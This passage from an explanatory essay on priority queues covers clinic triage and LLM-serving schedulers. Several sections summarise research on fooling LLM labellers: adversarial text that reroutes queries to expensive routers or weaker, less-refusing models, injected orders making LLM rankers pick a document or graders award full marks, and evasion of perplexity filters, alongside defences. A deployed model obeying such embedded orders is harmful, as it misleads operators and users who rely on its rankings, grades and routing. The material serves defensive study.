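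| Defence | Attackers' speed-up | Ordinary requests that finished later | Slowdown of ordinary requests, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (floor tests) | 1.43 | 37% | 1.35 |
| Floor of 80 tokens | 1.36 | 27% | 1.26 |
| Floor of 120 tokens | 1.20 | 59% | 1.22 |
| None (grouping tests) | 1.42 | 55% | 1.43 |
| Groups of 32 tokens | 1.42 | 51% | 1.38 |
| Groups of 64 tokens | 1.35 | 40% | 1.21 |
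| Groups of 128 tokens | 1.25 | 44% | 1.13 |

Groups of 128 tokens cut the speed-up from 1.42 to 1.25. This kind of defence may not be able to cut it much further, because the added text gave a speed-up of 1.18 even with the original forecast. The higher floor also slowed the attackers, but it delayed more of the ordinary requests, though each by less.

Both defences discard information about honest requests, though here a floor changed ordinary requests' completion times by 3% or less when nobody attacked. But the original probe forecast only about 105 tokens for a typical request, so groups of 128 put many honest requests in the same group as the attackers. With the more accurate probe, a typical honest forecast of 416 tokens would round up to 512, while an attacked forecast of 48 would round up to 128, leaving the attacker still far ahead in the queue. An operator with good forecasts would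 need much wider groups, and would lose more of the benefit of serving short jobs first.

Dai and colleagues also suggest training the probe on attacked requests, checking whether small changes to a request alter its forecast a lot, and giving requests credit for time spent waiting (ageing, described in the next section). Dynamo's cruder predictor uses only lengths, so the choice of words can't mislead it, although a client could still game the lengths.

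### Getting the stronger model

Similar attacks had already worked on routers, which ration access to an expensive model. A typical router scores how difficult a query looks and sends it to the expensive model if the score passes a threshold, or to a cheaper model otherwise. The operator sets the threshold to control costs, for example so that half of all queries go to each model. According to *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025), a customer might raise the score to get the better model's answers at the cheaper service's price, or an attacker might raise it to run up the operator's bill.

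The attack adds about ten tokens to a query. Finding these tokens required only the router's scores, not knowledge of its inner workings, and took 6 to 31 minutes on average, depending on the router. The same tokens then worked on almost any query. Across four open-source routers and three sets of questions, the attack moved 73% to 100% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model to the more expensive one.

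Plain instructions to treat the query as difficult were much less reliable. The table shows the share of queries moved to the expensive model in the multiple-choice test:

| How the router scores a query | Optimised text | Random words | Plain instructions (four wordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 90% | 49% | 28–54% |
| Matrix factorisation (matching queries to models) | 78% | 6% | 0% |
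| Small text classifier | 100% | 14% | 0–100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 95% | 68% | 0–26% |

Instructions sometimes backfired. On school maths problems, all four wordings made the matrix-factorisation router send the cheap model every query that would otherwise have gone to the expensive one. But one wording, written by Google's Gemini, made the text classifier send 98% to 100% of queries to the expensive model on all three sets of questions. Random words also worked surprisingly often, which suggests that some routers treat unusual text as a sign of difficulty.

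Unlike the attack on TRAIL, this one didn't make the answers noticeably worse. The models that wrote them mostly ignored the odd words, and the better model raised the share of maths problems answered correctly from 44–50% to 63–67%. A customer who attacks a router can therefore get better answers and benefit financially.

The attack also worked, less well, without access to the target. Texts built for one open-source router moved about 70% of queries on average when Shafran and colleagues used them on another, compared with 94% on the router they were built for. The weakest combination moved 16%. Results on commercial services, in their 2024 versions, varied more:

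- Unify sent 79% to 91% of the affected queries to the expensive model, and the total bill rose by a factor of 1.7.
- NotDiamond sent only 15% to 21%, but it already used the expensive model for 82% of ordinary queries.
- OpenRouter sent every query to GPT-4o with 9 of the 40 texts, which raised the cost more than eightfold. The other texts had no effect.

Some users may fake a lower label, even where nobody would fake a higher one, because the weaker model may refuse fewer harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested this with 250 harmful prompts. On the most vulnerable router, added text raised the share that received a harmful answer from 43% to 73%. They also cite a 2025 report by Adversa AI that a short everyday phrase was enough to send harmful requests to a less secure model behind GPT-5's router.

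### Filters for suspicious text

Optimised text often looks like gibberish, so an operator could try to filter it out. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words in a text. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of attacked queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. They then searched for text that would raise the router's score and also have ordinary perplexity. The same threshold caught none of the new queries, and the new texts still moved between 51% and 100% of queries to the expensive model.

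Readable text can pass a perplexity filter without any special effort. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write introductions that made a query resemble the demanding questions routers usually send to the expensive model. Adding these introductions moved 41% to 90% of maths queries to that model, depending on the router, and a perplexity filter caught none of them. The researchers treat this as an attack by someone who knows nothing about the router. However, they used the four tested routers to help choose the difficult questions on which GPT-4o based its text, so a real outsider might do worse.

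A language model could check or rewrite each query before it reaches the router, but Shafran and colleagues point out that this adds a model call to every query, which may cost as much as the router saves. Zhang and colleagues' filter, RerouteGuard, avoids most of that expense. It compares each new query with four known ordinary ones, using a small network trained to tell whether two queries are of the same kind, and blocks the query if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. The check takes about nine milliseconds.

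The RerouteGuard filter caught nearly 100% of attacks in the main tests. It had trained on other texts made by the same three methods, so the figure doesn't show how well it would recognise a new method. Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the filter. Attackers who could see only the scores from the filter and the router never succeeded. Those with full access to both succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the filter. An operator is therefore much safer keeping the filter's inner workings private than publishing them.

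False alarms may be the bigger problem. The paper reports an average false alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. If 10 queries in 1,000 carry an attack and the filter catches them all but wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, it blocks about 25 legitimate queries along with the 10 attacks. In a separate test on 11,421 legitimate but difficult questions, accuracy was 96%, so the filter would have blocked roughly 460 questions from the users who most need the expensive model. Sending flagged queries to the cheap model instead of blocking them would harm these users less and still leave attackers with nothing to gain.

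### Orders to rankers and graders

General-purpose language models also rank and score things, and plain instructions can be very effective at misleading them. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied search systems in which a language model decides which documents best answer a query. They took a document the model had not ranked first and added either a direct order to choose it or a false criterion for relevance. The attacker needed no access to the model, only the ability to write part of a document.

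The model compared two documents, picked the best of four, or ranked four. The table shows how often the altered document came first when the text was at its end. "B" stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of model size.

| Model | Two documents, order | Two documents, false criterion | Best of four, order | Best of four, false criterion | Four in order, false criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
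| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Direct orders worked less well when the model had to rank all four documents, reaching 40% with GPT-4.1-mini and 55% with Llama-3.3-70B. These two figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because Yin and colleagues changed the wording for this task after the original led to invalid replies.

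Larger models were generally easier to mislead, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed direct instructions 99.9% of the time when it compared two documents. The smallest Gemma model seldom followed them, but it also ranked documents very poorly. Its top ten results scored 0.23, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 for a simple keyword search.

Flan-T5 is the more interesting exception because it ranked well and still resisted. It is an encoder-decoder model, so it reads the whole input in both directions before generating output, while the others process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this design or the model's training may explain the resistance, but they didn't test the two explanations separately. The table has a gap for Flan-T5 because it failed to produce valid answers when asked to put four documents in order.

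In a worst-case test of search results, every irrelevant document among the first 100 carried the added text. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30, so users would have been better off with the keyword search alone. The larger Flan-T5 model's score stayed at about 0.7. The same weakness could affect a content platform that asks a language model to pick the most serious of several user reports, or a security team whose alerts quote text written by an intruder.

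Misleading text can change scores as well as rankings. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested whether language models could help grade Estonia's school-leaving essays. In a side experiment, they added a sentence to 100 essays by ninth-grade students ordering the grader to award full marks. GPT-4.1 then gave the essays 6.43 more points out of 27 on average. Every essay gained between 2 and 16 points.

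That gain is large given that GPT-4.1 gave the whole year group nearly 18 points on average without the added sentence, which left only about nine points to gain. The model also graded each essay in nine separate passes, one for each aspect of the writing, so the sentence had to work in nearly all of them to produce the largest gains. But Karjus and colleagues describe the experiment as unsystematic. It covered one model and one added sentence, and the grading prompt had no protection against such sentences. They suggest telling the model to ignore orders inside the essay and keeping a human in the process, but they didn't measure how much either would help.

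### Which attack works on which labeller

Plain orders worked best on general-purpose language models, which are trained to follow instructions and can confuse the claimant's text with the operator's. A probe or small classifier only turns text into a number, so it processes an order like any other text, and the score may move in either direction. The router based on a fine-tuned language model fell in between. It had been trained to give scores rather than follow requests, and the four instructions moved at most 55% of queries in any question set. Flan-T5 resisted this kind of order even though it can follow instructions.

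Most of the routers that ignored plain instructions still failed almost completely against text optimised by an automated search. Yin and colleagues tested only readable text, so Flan-T5's low rates don't show how it would perform against such optimised text.

The best labeller therefore depends partly on who the claimants are. Anyone can type an order to the model, so a clinic whose patients write their own messages has good reason to prefer a trained classifier to a general chatbot. A classifier would give less protection to a company that sells access to language models, because its customers can run automated searches for text that misleads the classifier.

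This difference shrinks if one person can find a text that others can copy. The text for routers worked on nearly all requests, although the one for TRAIL was made for a single request. In the clinic, a ready-made line would spare patients from learning which symptoms to invent, and that could be enough to make cheating widespread where patients had been honest. However, a clinician who opens the message can spot an order to the model, or a string of nonsense, much more easily than she can tell invented chest pain from real chest pain.

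All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Llama 3 family, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models could be easier or harder to mislead. The more capable models in Yin and colleagues' tests were usually easier to mislead, but researchers are also developing protections against injected instructions. A labeller also has to be cheap and fast, so an operator may keep using a small, older model long after the newest models have become harder to fool.

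## How low-priority work is starved and how ageing prevents it

Starvation means waiting without bound because higher-labelled work keeps going first, and it depends mainly on load. When load is below 1, the clinician can do more work than arrives, so even under strict priority the fast line regularly runs empty and she turns to the slow one. Patients with low labels may wait a very long time, but she eventually sees everyone who stays.

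That can still take a long time. At a load of 0.9, routine patients in the clinic wait about 110 minutes. At a load of 0.99, the same formula gives 9.9 / (0.802 × 0.01), or 1,234 minutes, while urgent patients wait 12. The difference between a 20-hour wait and starvation matters to the clinic, even if not to the patient, because below full load the clinic can shorten the longest waits by changing the order of service, while above full load the clinician can't keep up in any order.

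### When work arrives faster than the clinic can do it

Suppose a bad winter raises the load to 1.1, or 6.6 patients an hour for a clinician who can see six. Work labelled high accounts for 0.6 of that 1.1, and work labelled low for 0.5. Strict priority gives the high-labelled work the 0.6 it needs, which leaves 0.4 of the clinician's time for 0.5 of low-labelled work, so the backlog grows by six minutes of work every hour. Ignoring random variation, the wait for the next routine patient she calls in grows by 12 minutes every hour, reaching 96 minutes after eight hours.

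Now suppose that some routine patients exaggerate and the work labelled high rises to 1.0. The fast line then takes nearly all of the clinician's time, leaving almost nothing for the 0.1 still labelled low. A few honest routine patients may get through if the fast line happens to run empty, but their share of her time falls towards zero for as long as the overload lasts. Exaggeration adds no work, so the total backlog still grows by six minutes of work an hour, but nearly all of the shortfall now falls on the patients who kept their low labels.

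The same limit applies to servers that put short jobs first. *EWSJF* (2026), a scheduler design for language models, states that a system never serves long requests if short ones alone arrive as fast as it can serve them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, looked for starvation on a language-model server at a load of about 0.99 and found none. In their test, 90% of requests needed answers of about 100 tokens and 10% needed about 6,000. They defined starvation as a trend of long requests taking systematically longer the later they arrive. Under four schedulers, including two that favour short jobs, the trend was negligible, at about 0.0003 seconds per request.

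This doesn't contradict the clinic example, because at a load of 0.99 the server still has slightly more capacity than work. At 1.1, the wait in the routine line grows by 12 minutes an hour, which is the trend Li and colleagues looked for. Their test also gives little evidence about how long waits can get below full load, because there was probably little queueing for the schedulers to rearrange. Long requests took about 88 seconds on average and short ones about 2.8 under every scheduler, even the one that didn't favour short jobs.

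### Promotion after a fixed wait

The simplest form of ageing is a time limit. *Clairvoyant* (2026), a scheduler for servers that handle one request at a time, checks before starting each request whether any has waited past the limit. If so, it starts the one that has waited longest, whatever its predicted length. With the chosen limit, the 95th-percentile latency of long requests rose by less than 20%, and short requests kept most of their advantage.

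PARS, which Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ranking Before Serving*, also puts requests with short predicted answers first. It raises the priority of any request that has waited more than two minutes, a default the operator can change. Tao and colleagues ran PARS with and without this rule and found that it raised average latency slightly but cut 90th-percentile latency significantly, especially when requests arrived quickly.

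However, they measured latency per token of the answer. A two-minute wait adds 12 seconds per token to a 10-token answer but only 0.12 seconds per token to a 1,000-token one, so this measure gives little weight to delays in the long requests the rule is meant to protect.

A time limit works worst when the queue is crowded. If the clinic promotes everyone who has waited an hour, many routine patients will qualify at a load of 0.9, and nearly all will when the clinic is overloaded. The queue then becomes closer to first-come-first-served, and urgent patients wait behind promoted routine patients.

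A promoted patient, even an honest one, takes up as much of the fast line as an exaggerator. In the clinic, promoting half of the routine patients therefore raises the urgent wait from 11 minutes to about 20, just as exaggeration by half of them did. *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) approximates this effect by counting promoted requests as part of the fast class.

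Their remedy is to ration promotions:

1. A long request becomes eligible once it has waited longer than a chosen percentile of past waits.
2. After every k short requests that the server admits, it owes one promotion.
3. The debt remains until the server actually admits an eligible long request, and then the count starts again.

With k set to 4, promotions can take at most one admission in five, no matter how many long requests have passed the limit. In simulations, including runs on 100 stretches of real traffic from Microsoft Azure, the slowest long requests finished much sooner than under a pure short-first rule, and the server kept much of that rule's gain in average speed.

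### Counting missed turns and past service

Other language-model servers decide when to promote a request without using a time limit. Chimera (Ni, Hua and colleagues, 2026) serves chains of requests in which several AI agents work on one task, and puts the chains with the least predicted work first. It counts the consecutive scheduling rounds in which it passes over each waiting request. When the count exceeds a threshold, the request moves ahead of all ordinary requests for a set number of rounds and then returns to its normal place, so a long request can't hold the front of the queue until it finishes.

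Autellix, from Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025), also serves programs that call a language model many times. It favours programs that have used the least of the model's time so far, rather than predicting their length. A program that has already used ten minutes therefore doesn't return to top priority with each new call.

Luo and colleagues rejected promotion after a fixed wait because it would undo this. Calls from long programs would pass the limit, enter the top queue and interrupt short programs again. Autellix instead promotes a call when

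(total waiting time) / (total service time) ≥ β,

where both totals cover the program's earlier calls as well as the current one, and the operator chooses β. Suppose β is 3. A program that has waited 120 seconds and received 100 seconds of service has a ratio of 1.2 and stays where it is. One that has waited 60 seconds and received 5 has a ratio of 12 and moves up. A 60-second time limit would have promoted both.

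| System | Normal order | When it promotes a request |
|---|---|---|
| PARS | Shortest predicted answer first | After two minutes of waiting, by default |
| Chimera | Least predicted work left in the chain first | After too many missed rounds in a row |
| Autellix | Least service received by the program first | When waiting is large relative to service received |

The time a program has already run is harder to fake than a prediction, because odd wording in a prompt can't change it. But Autellix has to know which calls belong to the same program. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype doesn't stop users from altering the software that attaches this information. A user who labelled every call as a new program could presumably keep returning to the top queue.

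The published results mostly cover whole systems, so they don't show how much the anti-starvation rules contribute. Autellix had lower 95th and 99th percentile latencies than two other schedulers in seven of eight comparisons. One of those schedulers, which favoured short calls without tracking programs, improved average latency on chatbot conversations but did badly on the slowest cases. Chimera cut overall latency by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. In their main experiments, Ni and colleagues tested its router and length predictor separately, but not its promotion counter.

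### Priority that grows with waiting time

A queue can also raise everyone's priority gradually. The queueing theorist Leonard Kleinrock proposed this in 1964, and researchers now call it accumulating priority. *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) describes the usual version, in which patients gain points at a constant rate set by their class and can overtake patients with higher priorities.

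Suppose urgent patients gain 5 points a minute and routine patients gain 1. A routine patient who has waited 50 minutes has 50 points, which puts him ahead of any urgent patient who has waited less than 10 minutes. An urgent patient who arrives at that moment starts at zero and catches up after 12.5 minutes, when both have 62.5 points. If the clinician becomes free before then, she takes the routine patient first.

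In general, a routine patient goes first if he has waited more than five times as long as the urgent one. If he is seen after 100 minutes, only urgent patients who arrived in the first 80 minutes of his wait can have overtaken him. Under strict priority, an urgent patient who arrived in the final minute could also have overtaken him.

In the overloaded clinic where exaggeration had raised the fast line's load to 1.0, honest routine patients had almost no chance of being seen. Letting priority grow with waiting time ends this starvation, and these patients get about two thirds of the clinic time they need. Their wait grows by 20 minutes for each hour of overload, while the wait in the fast line grows by 4 minutes. After eight hours, the next honest routine patient to be seen has waited 160 minutes.

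That protection is expensive in normal conditions. For two classes, Kleinrock's formulas become

W_low = W / (1 − r_high × (1 − g))

W_high = W − r_low × (1 − g) × W_low,

where W is the wait under first-come-first-served, r_low is the load labelled low and g is the low rate divided by the high one, here 1/5. Setting g to 0 gives strict priority, and setting it to 1 gives first-come-first-served.

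| Clinic | Strict: high label | Strict: low label | Growing: high label | Growing: low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load 0.9, perfect labels | 11 min | 110 min | 29 min | 105 min |
| Load 0.9, a quarter of urgent patients missed | 10 min | 104 min | 28 min | 101 min |
| Load 0.99, perfect labels | 12 min | 1,234 min | 245 min | 1,176 min |

In the first row, urgent patients wait 18 minutes longer and routine patients wait only 5 minutes less, because four routine patients share the time each urgent patient gives up. With rates of 20 and 1, the wait for urgent patients would rise less, to 16 minutes, and routine patients would wait 109 minutes. But a routine patient would then go ahead of an urgent one only after waiting 20 times as long.

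Ageing is a weak safeguard against misclassification. It moves a missed urgent patient forward even if nobody notices the mistake, but in the second row that patient still waits 101 minutes instead of 104. The three in four urgent patients who are labelled correctly wait 28 minutes instead of 10, and the average wait over all urgent patients rises from 34 minutes to 46. Ageing treats the missed patient like every other routine patient because the system has no information that distinguishes them.

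Ageing is more useful against exaggeration. With these rates, a lone exaggerator saves 76 minutes, compared with 99 under strict priority. If everyone else exaggerates, the one honest patient waits 321 minutes instead of 900. Ageing thus reduces the disadvantage of being honest, but patients still have a reason to exaggerate.

### Static and accumulating priorities in a crowded hospital

The last row of the table illustrates the main result of *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020) prove that with growing priority, every class's wait increases without limit as load approaches 1, in inverse proportion to the rate at which the class gains points. With static priority, like the clinic's strict rule, only the lowest class's wait increases without limit.

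This happens because patients gain points as they wait. When the routine line is long, the patients at its front have waited for hours and have high scores, so a new urgent patient must wait a long time to pass them. In the clinic at a load of 0.99, growing priority increases the wait for urgent patients from 12 minutes to four hours, while shortening the wait of about 20 hours for routine patients by less than one hour.

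The damage is smaller in a short overload. At a load of 1.1 with 0.6 labelled high, ageing rates of 5 for urgent work and 1 for routine work make the urgent wait grow by about 2 minutes an hour and the routine wait by about 10. Under strict priority, the urgent wait doesn't grow and the routine wait grows by about 12 minutes an hour. A clinic might accept the slower urgent service for an afternoon, but a hospital that is overfull all winter probably shouldn't accept it.

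Oz and colleagues propose a mixture in which the lowest class always goes last, as under static priority, while the classes above it use growing priority among themselves. Alternatively, a hospital can use growing priority in normal times and switch to static priority during a surge. In their simulation, load jumped from 0.7 to 0.999 and all three classes' queues grew. After the switch, only the lowest class still had a long queue. A hospital might struggle to time the switch well, because it is hard to tell over a short period whether load is just below 1 or just above it.

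The case for static priority assumes that the model classifies patients correctly. If it has put some urgent patients in the lowest class, static priority leaves them waiting during a surge along with the rest of that class. Priority that grows with waiting time would eventually reach them, but it would delay correctly labelled urgent patients in the meantime. Which rule does less harm therefore depends on how often the model misses urgent cases and how much more dangerous a very long wait is than a moderately long one.

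A compromise is to delay the start of ageing. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) analyses a queue in which lower-priority customers gain no points until they have waited a fixed time. If the clinic set that time to an hour, the routine patient who had waited 50 minutes couldn't go ahead of anyone urgent. Emergency doctors seem to do something similar without a formula. Oz and colleagues cite observational studies in which a patient's chance of being seen rose faster as the wait approached an official target.

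### Growing priority for short and long jobs

Servers can apply the same idea to job length. *Duration Aware Scheduling for ASR Serving Under Workload Drift* (2026), a study of speech-recognition servers, uses a rule called highest response ratio next:

response ratio = (waiting time + estimated job time) / estimated job time.

A one-minute job reaches a ratio of 3 after waiting two minutes, while a ten-minute job must wait 20 minutes. Short jobs usually go first, but a long job's ratio keeps rising until it is the highest in the queue. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) describes another design, which lets the operator set how much waiting time counts relative to remaining work. An operator with impatient chat users can favour short requests, and one with many large batch jobs can give more protection against starvation.

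The label still matters under these rules because it sets how fast a request ages. Dividing by a forecast of 65 tokens instead of 365 makes a request's ratio rise 5.6 times as fast, so an attacker who lowers the forecast keeps much of the advantage.

Li and colleagues' own scheduler, UniBoost, does not use forecasts. It serves requests in order of arrival time minus a head start, which is larger for requests with short prompts and shrinks as the server writes more of the answer. If other requests have no head start, a request with a 30-second head start can overtake only those that arrived less than 30 seconds before it. On a mixture of reasoning tasks and ordinary requests, UniBoost's average latency was 19% worse than that of a version of TRAIL given the exact answer lengths, but its 99th-percentile latency was 35% better. An operator would have to decide whether faster service for the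 slowest 1% of requests justifies a higher average latency.

### Reserved shares and rejection

An operator can guarantee each class a share of capacity instead of ageing individual requests. Suppose the overloaded clinic reserves 40% of the clinician's time for low-labelled patients and gives any unused part to the fast line. While the high-labelled load is 0.6, the reserve changes nothing, because low-labelled patients already get 40%. If exaggeration raises the high-labelled load to 1.0, the remaining 0.1 of honestly labelled routine work still gets all the time it needs. The backlog builds up in the fast line, where the wait grows by 6 minutes an hour.

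This shifts the shortfall to the line that the exaggerators joined, but truly urgent patients are in that line too, so the reserve must leave enough time for them. If the clinic reserved 50% of its time and truly urgent patients needed 60%, their backlog would grow even if everyone were honest.

When jobs differ in length, the operator has to divide capacity by the amount of work, not the number of turns. One method, deficit round robin, gives each class credit every turn. If a class gets 500 tokens of credit per turn and its next job needs 1,500, the job is sent on the third turn. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a simulation of a company that sends requests to an outside language-model provider. It compared a version weighted towards short requests with one that alternated between short and long requests, in a workload where 70% of requests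 were long.

| Rule | Short requests, 90th percentile | Long requests, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 10.3 s | 48.5 s |
| Weighted towards short requests | 7.5 s | 104.6 s |
| Alternating turns | 7.0 s | 56.9 s |

Favouring short requests more than doubled the latency of the slowest long ones. Alternating turns raised it by only 17% and served short requests at least as well. Its half-second advantage for short requests is surprising and may be chance, since Yuan and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. The difference for long requests is much larger and fits the clinic calculation, in which a guaranteed share prevents the worst waits.

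No reserve or ageing rule can end an overload, because the work still exceeds the capacity. The operator has to add capacity or turn work away. To cut its load from 1.1 to 0.9, the clinic would need to send 18% of its patients, or 1.2 an hour, elsewhere. Some patients may leave on their own. Oz and colleagues point out that if low-priority patients have a reasonably priced private alternative, they will start using it once the public wait gets too long, which can keep waits finite for every class.

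Yuan and colleagues' system calculates a score for how overloaded the provider seems, based on the work in progress, the queue and recent slow responses. At a score of 0.45 it starts postponing requests that need a lot of computation. At 0.65 it rejects very long requests, and at 0.80 it also rejects long ones, but it never rejects short ones.

Postponing requests without rejecting any worked badly. In a mixed workload under high load, the graduated rule rejected about 5 requests per run, postponed about 9 and completed 4.3 requests per second on time. A milder rule rejected none, postponed about 27 and completed only 1.4 per second on time, because the postponed requests stayed in the queue and delayed everything. When most requests were long, a harsher rule completed 2.0 per second on time, compared with 1.7 for the graduated rule. That difference was well within the variation between runs,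 and the harsher rule rejected twice as many requests.

A wrong label does more harm when low-priority work can be rejected as well as delayed. A request falsely forecast to need a short answer would move forward in the queue and also avoid rejection. In the clinic, an urgent patient with a low label would lose her place, so a clinic that turns away low-labelled patients has to send them somewhere that will examine them soon.

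## Making exaggeration unprofitable

Ageing and reserved shares limit the harm a false label does to other patients, but they leave much of the reward for getting one in place. An operator can also reduce that reward by checking claims for priority, rationing them, charging for them or deciding close cases by lottery.

### Audits and penalties

Suppose exaggerating saves a routine patient G minutes. With probability p, a nurse discovers the exaggeration before the consultation. The patient then loses the saving and also pays a penalty as unwelcome as F minutes of waiting. Exaggerating pays only when

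(1 − p) × G > p × F.

In the clinic, a lone exaggerator saves 99 minutes. If the nurse catches one exaggerator in ten, the penalty must be worth 0.9 × 99 / 0.1 = 891 minutes, or almost 15 hours. The penalty must be larger if the check comes too late to cancel the saving, as it did for heart patients who had their transplants before a board received the request. Exaggeration is then profitable when G > p × F, where G is the saving, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty, so the clinic needs a penalty of 990 minutes.

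Ending widespread exaggeration takes a larger penalty than preventing it, as the clinic example showed, and the difference is greater when the number of checks is fixed. When everyone is honest, 20 of every 100 patients have a high label, so two checks cover one in ten of them. If all the routine patients exaggerate, all 100 have a high label, and the same two checks give each patient a 2% chance of getting caught. The time saved by exaggerating also rises to 810 minutes. To make one patient stop, the clinic would need a penalty of 0.98 × 810 / 0.02 = 39,690 minutes, or nearly four weeks.

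Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study the same problem for agencies that allocate help such as housing for homeless people. The agency has some facts about each applicant in its records and depends on the applicant for the rest. Suppose it has k places, checks B of the k winners at random, and takes the place away from any liar it finds, along with a fine of c times the value of a place. Nobody gains by lying if

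(1 + c) × B / k ≥ 1.

This condition is the same as the clinic's, with B/k in place of p and c in place of F/G. With one check for every ten places, the fine must be nine times the value of a place. If a place is worth 99 minutes, the fine is again 891 minutes.

If everyone above a cut-off gets the resource, the best policy is to give every applicant who could have reached the cut-off by lying the same chance of being checked. If the agency checked some stories more often than others, liars would switch to the ones it checked less. It also shouldn't check people who would have qualified whatever they said, such as a patient whose medical record alone earns her a high label. When the number of places is fixed, the best policy is computationally hard to find, because each applicant's chances depend on what the others report. Estornell and colleagues show that checking the winners with equal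 probability is still close to the best policy if the left side of the condition is not far below 1.

These results assume that an audit always reveals the truth. A caseworker can often check a claim about someone's past by talking to people who know them, but a nurse can't prove that a patient had no chest pain an hour ago. Audits suit claims about things that leave evidence, such as a client program's statement that a person is waiting for its reply.

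### Honest mistakes

A man with indigestion may believe he is having a heart attack. If the clinic punished every patient whose case turned out to be routine, it would punish him for being frightened, and others like him might stop writing to the clinic. The nurse therefore has to judge whether a patient lied. This is harder than judging whether the case was urgent, and she will sometimes get it wrong.

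Suppose she catches every exaggerator she checks but also wrongly accuses one in 20 of the honest patients. The clinic can deter exaggeration with a few checks and a heavy penalty, or with many checks and a light one. For every 1,000 urgent patients with a high label, the options include:

| Patients checked | Penalty needed | Honest patients wrongly accused | Time each of them loses |
|---|---|---|---|
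| 10% | 891 min | 5 | 990 min |
| 20% | 396 min | 10 | 495 min |
| 50% | 99 min | 25 | 198 min |
| 100% | None | 50 | 99 min |

The wrongly accused patients lose a total of 4,950 minutes in every row. The choice depends on the cost of the checks and on whether delaying one urgent patient by an extra 16 hours is worse than delaying ten by an extra 99 minutes each.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) assumes that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. A planner who counts that harm should then prefer more checks and milder penalties than an organisation that pays for the checks but bears none of the harm. Such an organisation does best with the harshest penalty allowed and as few checks as possible. In one version of the model, the planner's ideal penalty doesn't depend on how much cheaters stand to gain, so if cheating becomes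 more profitable, the planner should check more people rather than raise the penalty. Once checks are frequent enough to deter cheating, further checks only produce more false accusations.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also let the organisation check different kinds of claim at different rates. A patient who could invent either chest pain or a collapse will be deterred only if the nurse checks both often enough. When the number of checks is fixed and patients have many overlapping options like these, choosing the best claims to check is computationally intractable in general.

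A clinic can hardly add hours to the wait of someone who may be ill, which rules out every row of the table except the last. Checking every high label should be manageable, because only one patient in five has one and the check could be a short phone call. Patients' reluctance to lie can reduce the number of checks needed. If a patient would rather wait an extra 50 minutes than exaggerate, checking half of the high labels is enough without any penalty, because an exaggerator then saves only 49.5 minutes on average. A company that sells access to a language model can use penalties more freely, since it can fine a customer or suspend an account without endangering anyone.

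Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, work out the best rule for allocating a single item when neither fines nor payments are possible. Suppose a government is choosing a town for a new hospital. Every town wants the hospital, and only that town knows how much good it would do there, but the government can find out by paying for a study. The best rule names a favoured town and a threshold in advance.

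Suppose a study costs 2, the threshold is 5 and town A is the favourite. Town B claims that the hospital would be worth 6 there, and C claims 4. Subtracting the cost of a study leaves net claims of 4 and 2. Both are below the threshold, so the government gives A the hospital without studying any town. If B had claimed 9, its net claim of 7 would have passed the threshold. The government would then have studied whichever of the three towns had the highest net claim and given it the hospital if the claim was true.

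B and C can win with their own claims only by passing a study, and A has no influence over whether their claims reach the threshold. A false claim therefore never helps anyone, even though the only penalty is losing the hospital. The drawback is that A sometimes gets a hospital that would have done slightly more good in B. A clinic could similarly give its last emergency appointment of the day to the patient who has waited longest, unless another patient's claim is strong enough to justify a call from a nurse. However, the theory covers only a single item and perfect checks, and in a real emergency checking takes time.

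### Budgets and credits

If the same people use a queue repeatedly, the operator can ration high-priority claims. Suppose each developer who shares a language-model server gets 20 high-priority requests a day. A developer who uses one on a background job has one fewer for a customer who is waiting. The operator doesn't need to know which requests are truly urgent, because the limit gives developers a reason to work that out.

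Limiting how many priority claims each person can make works only if people expect to need their claims later. Someone who contacts a clinic once a year has no reason to save one, and a developer with five left at the end of the day may as well use them on anything. The operator also has to stop people from opening extra accounts to get more claims.

The main objection to a budget is that it treats people with constant need as if they were overusing the system. If every patient gets two urgent requests a year, someone with heart failure may use both by February, while a healthy neighbour uses hers for sore throats. The clinic could make exceptions for the chronically ill, but then it would have to verify who qualifies.

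Recent work on sharing computers makes the difficulty more precise. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, consider users who each own part of a shared pool and need different amounts at different times. Their system, LendRecoup, gives a user one credit for each unit of her share that she leaves to others, and takes one away for each unit she uses beyond it. Credits increase the amount she can claim later, and debts reduce it. In their example, three users own one unit each:

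| User | Wants in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Receives without credits | Receives with credits |
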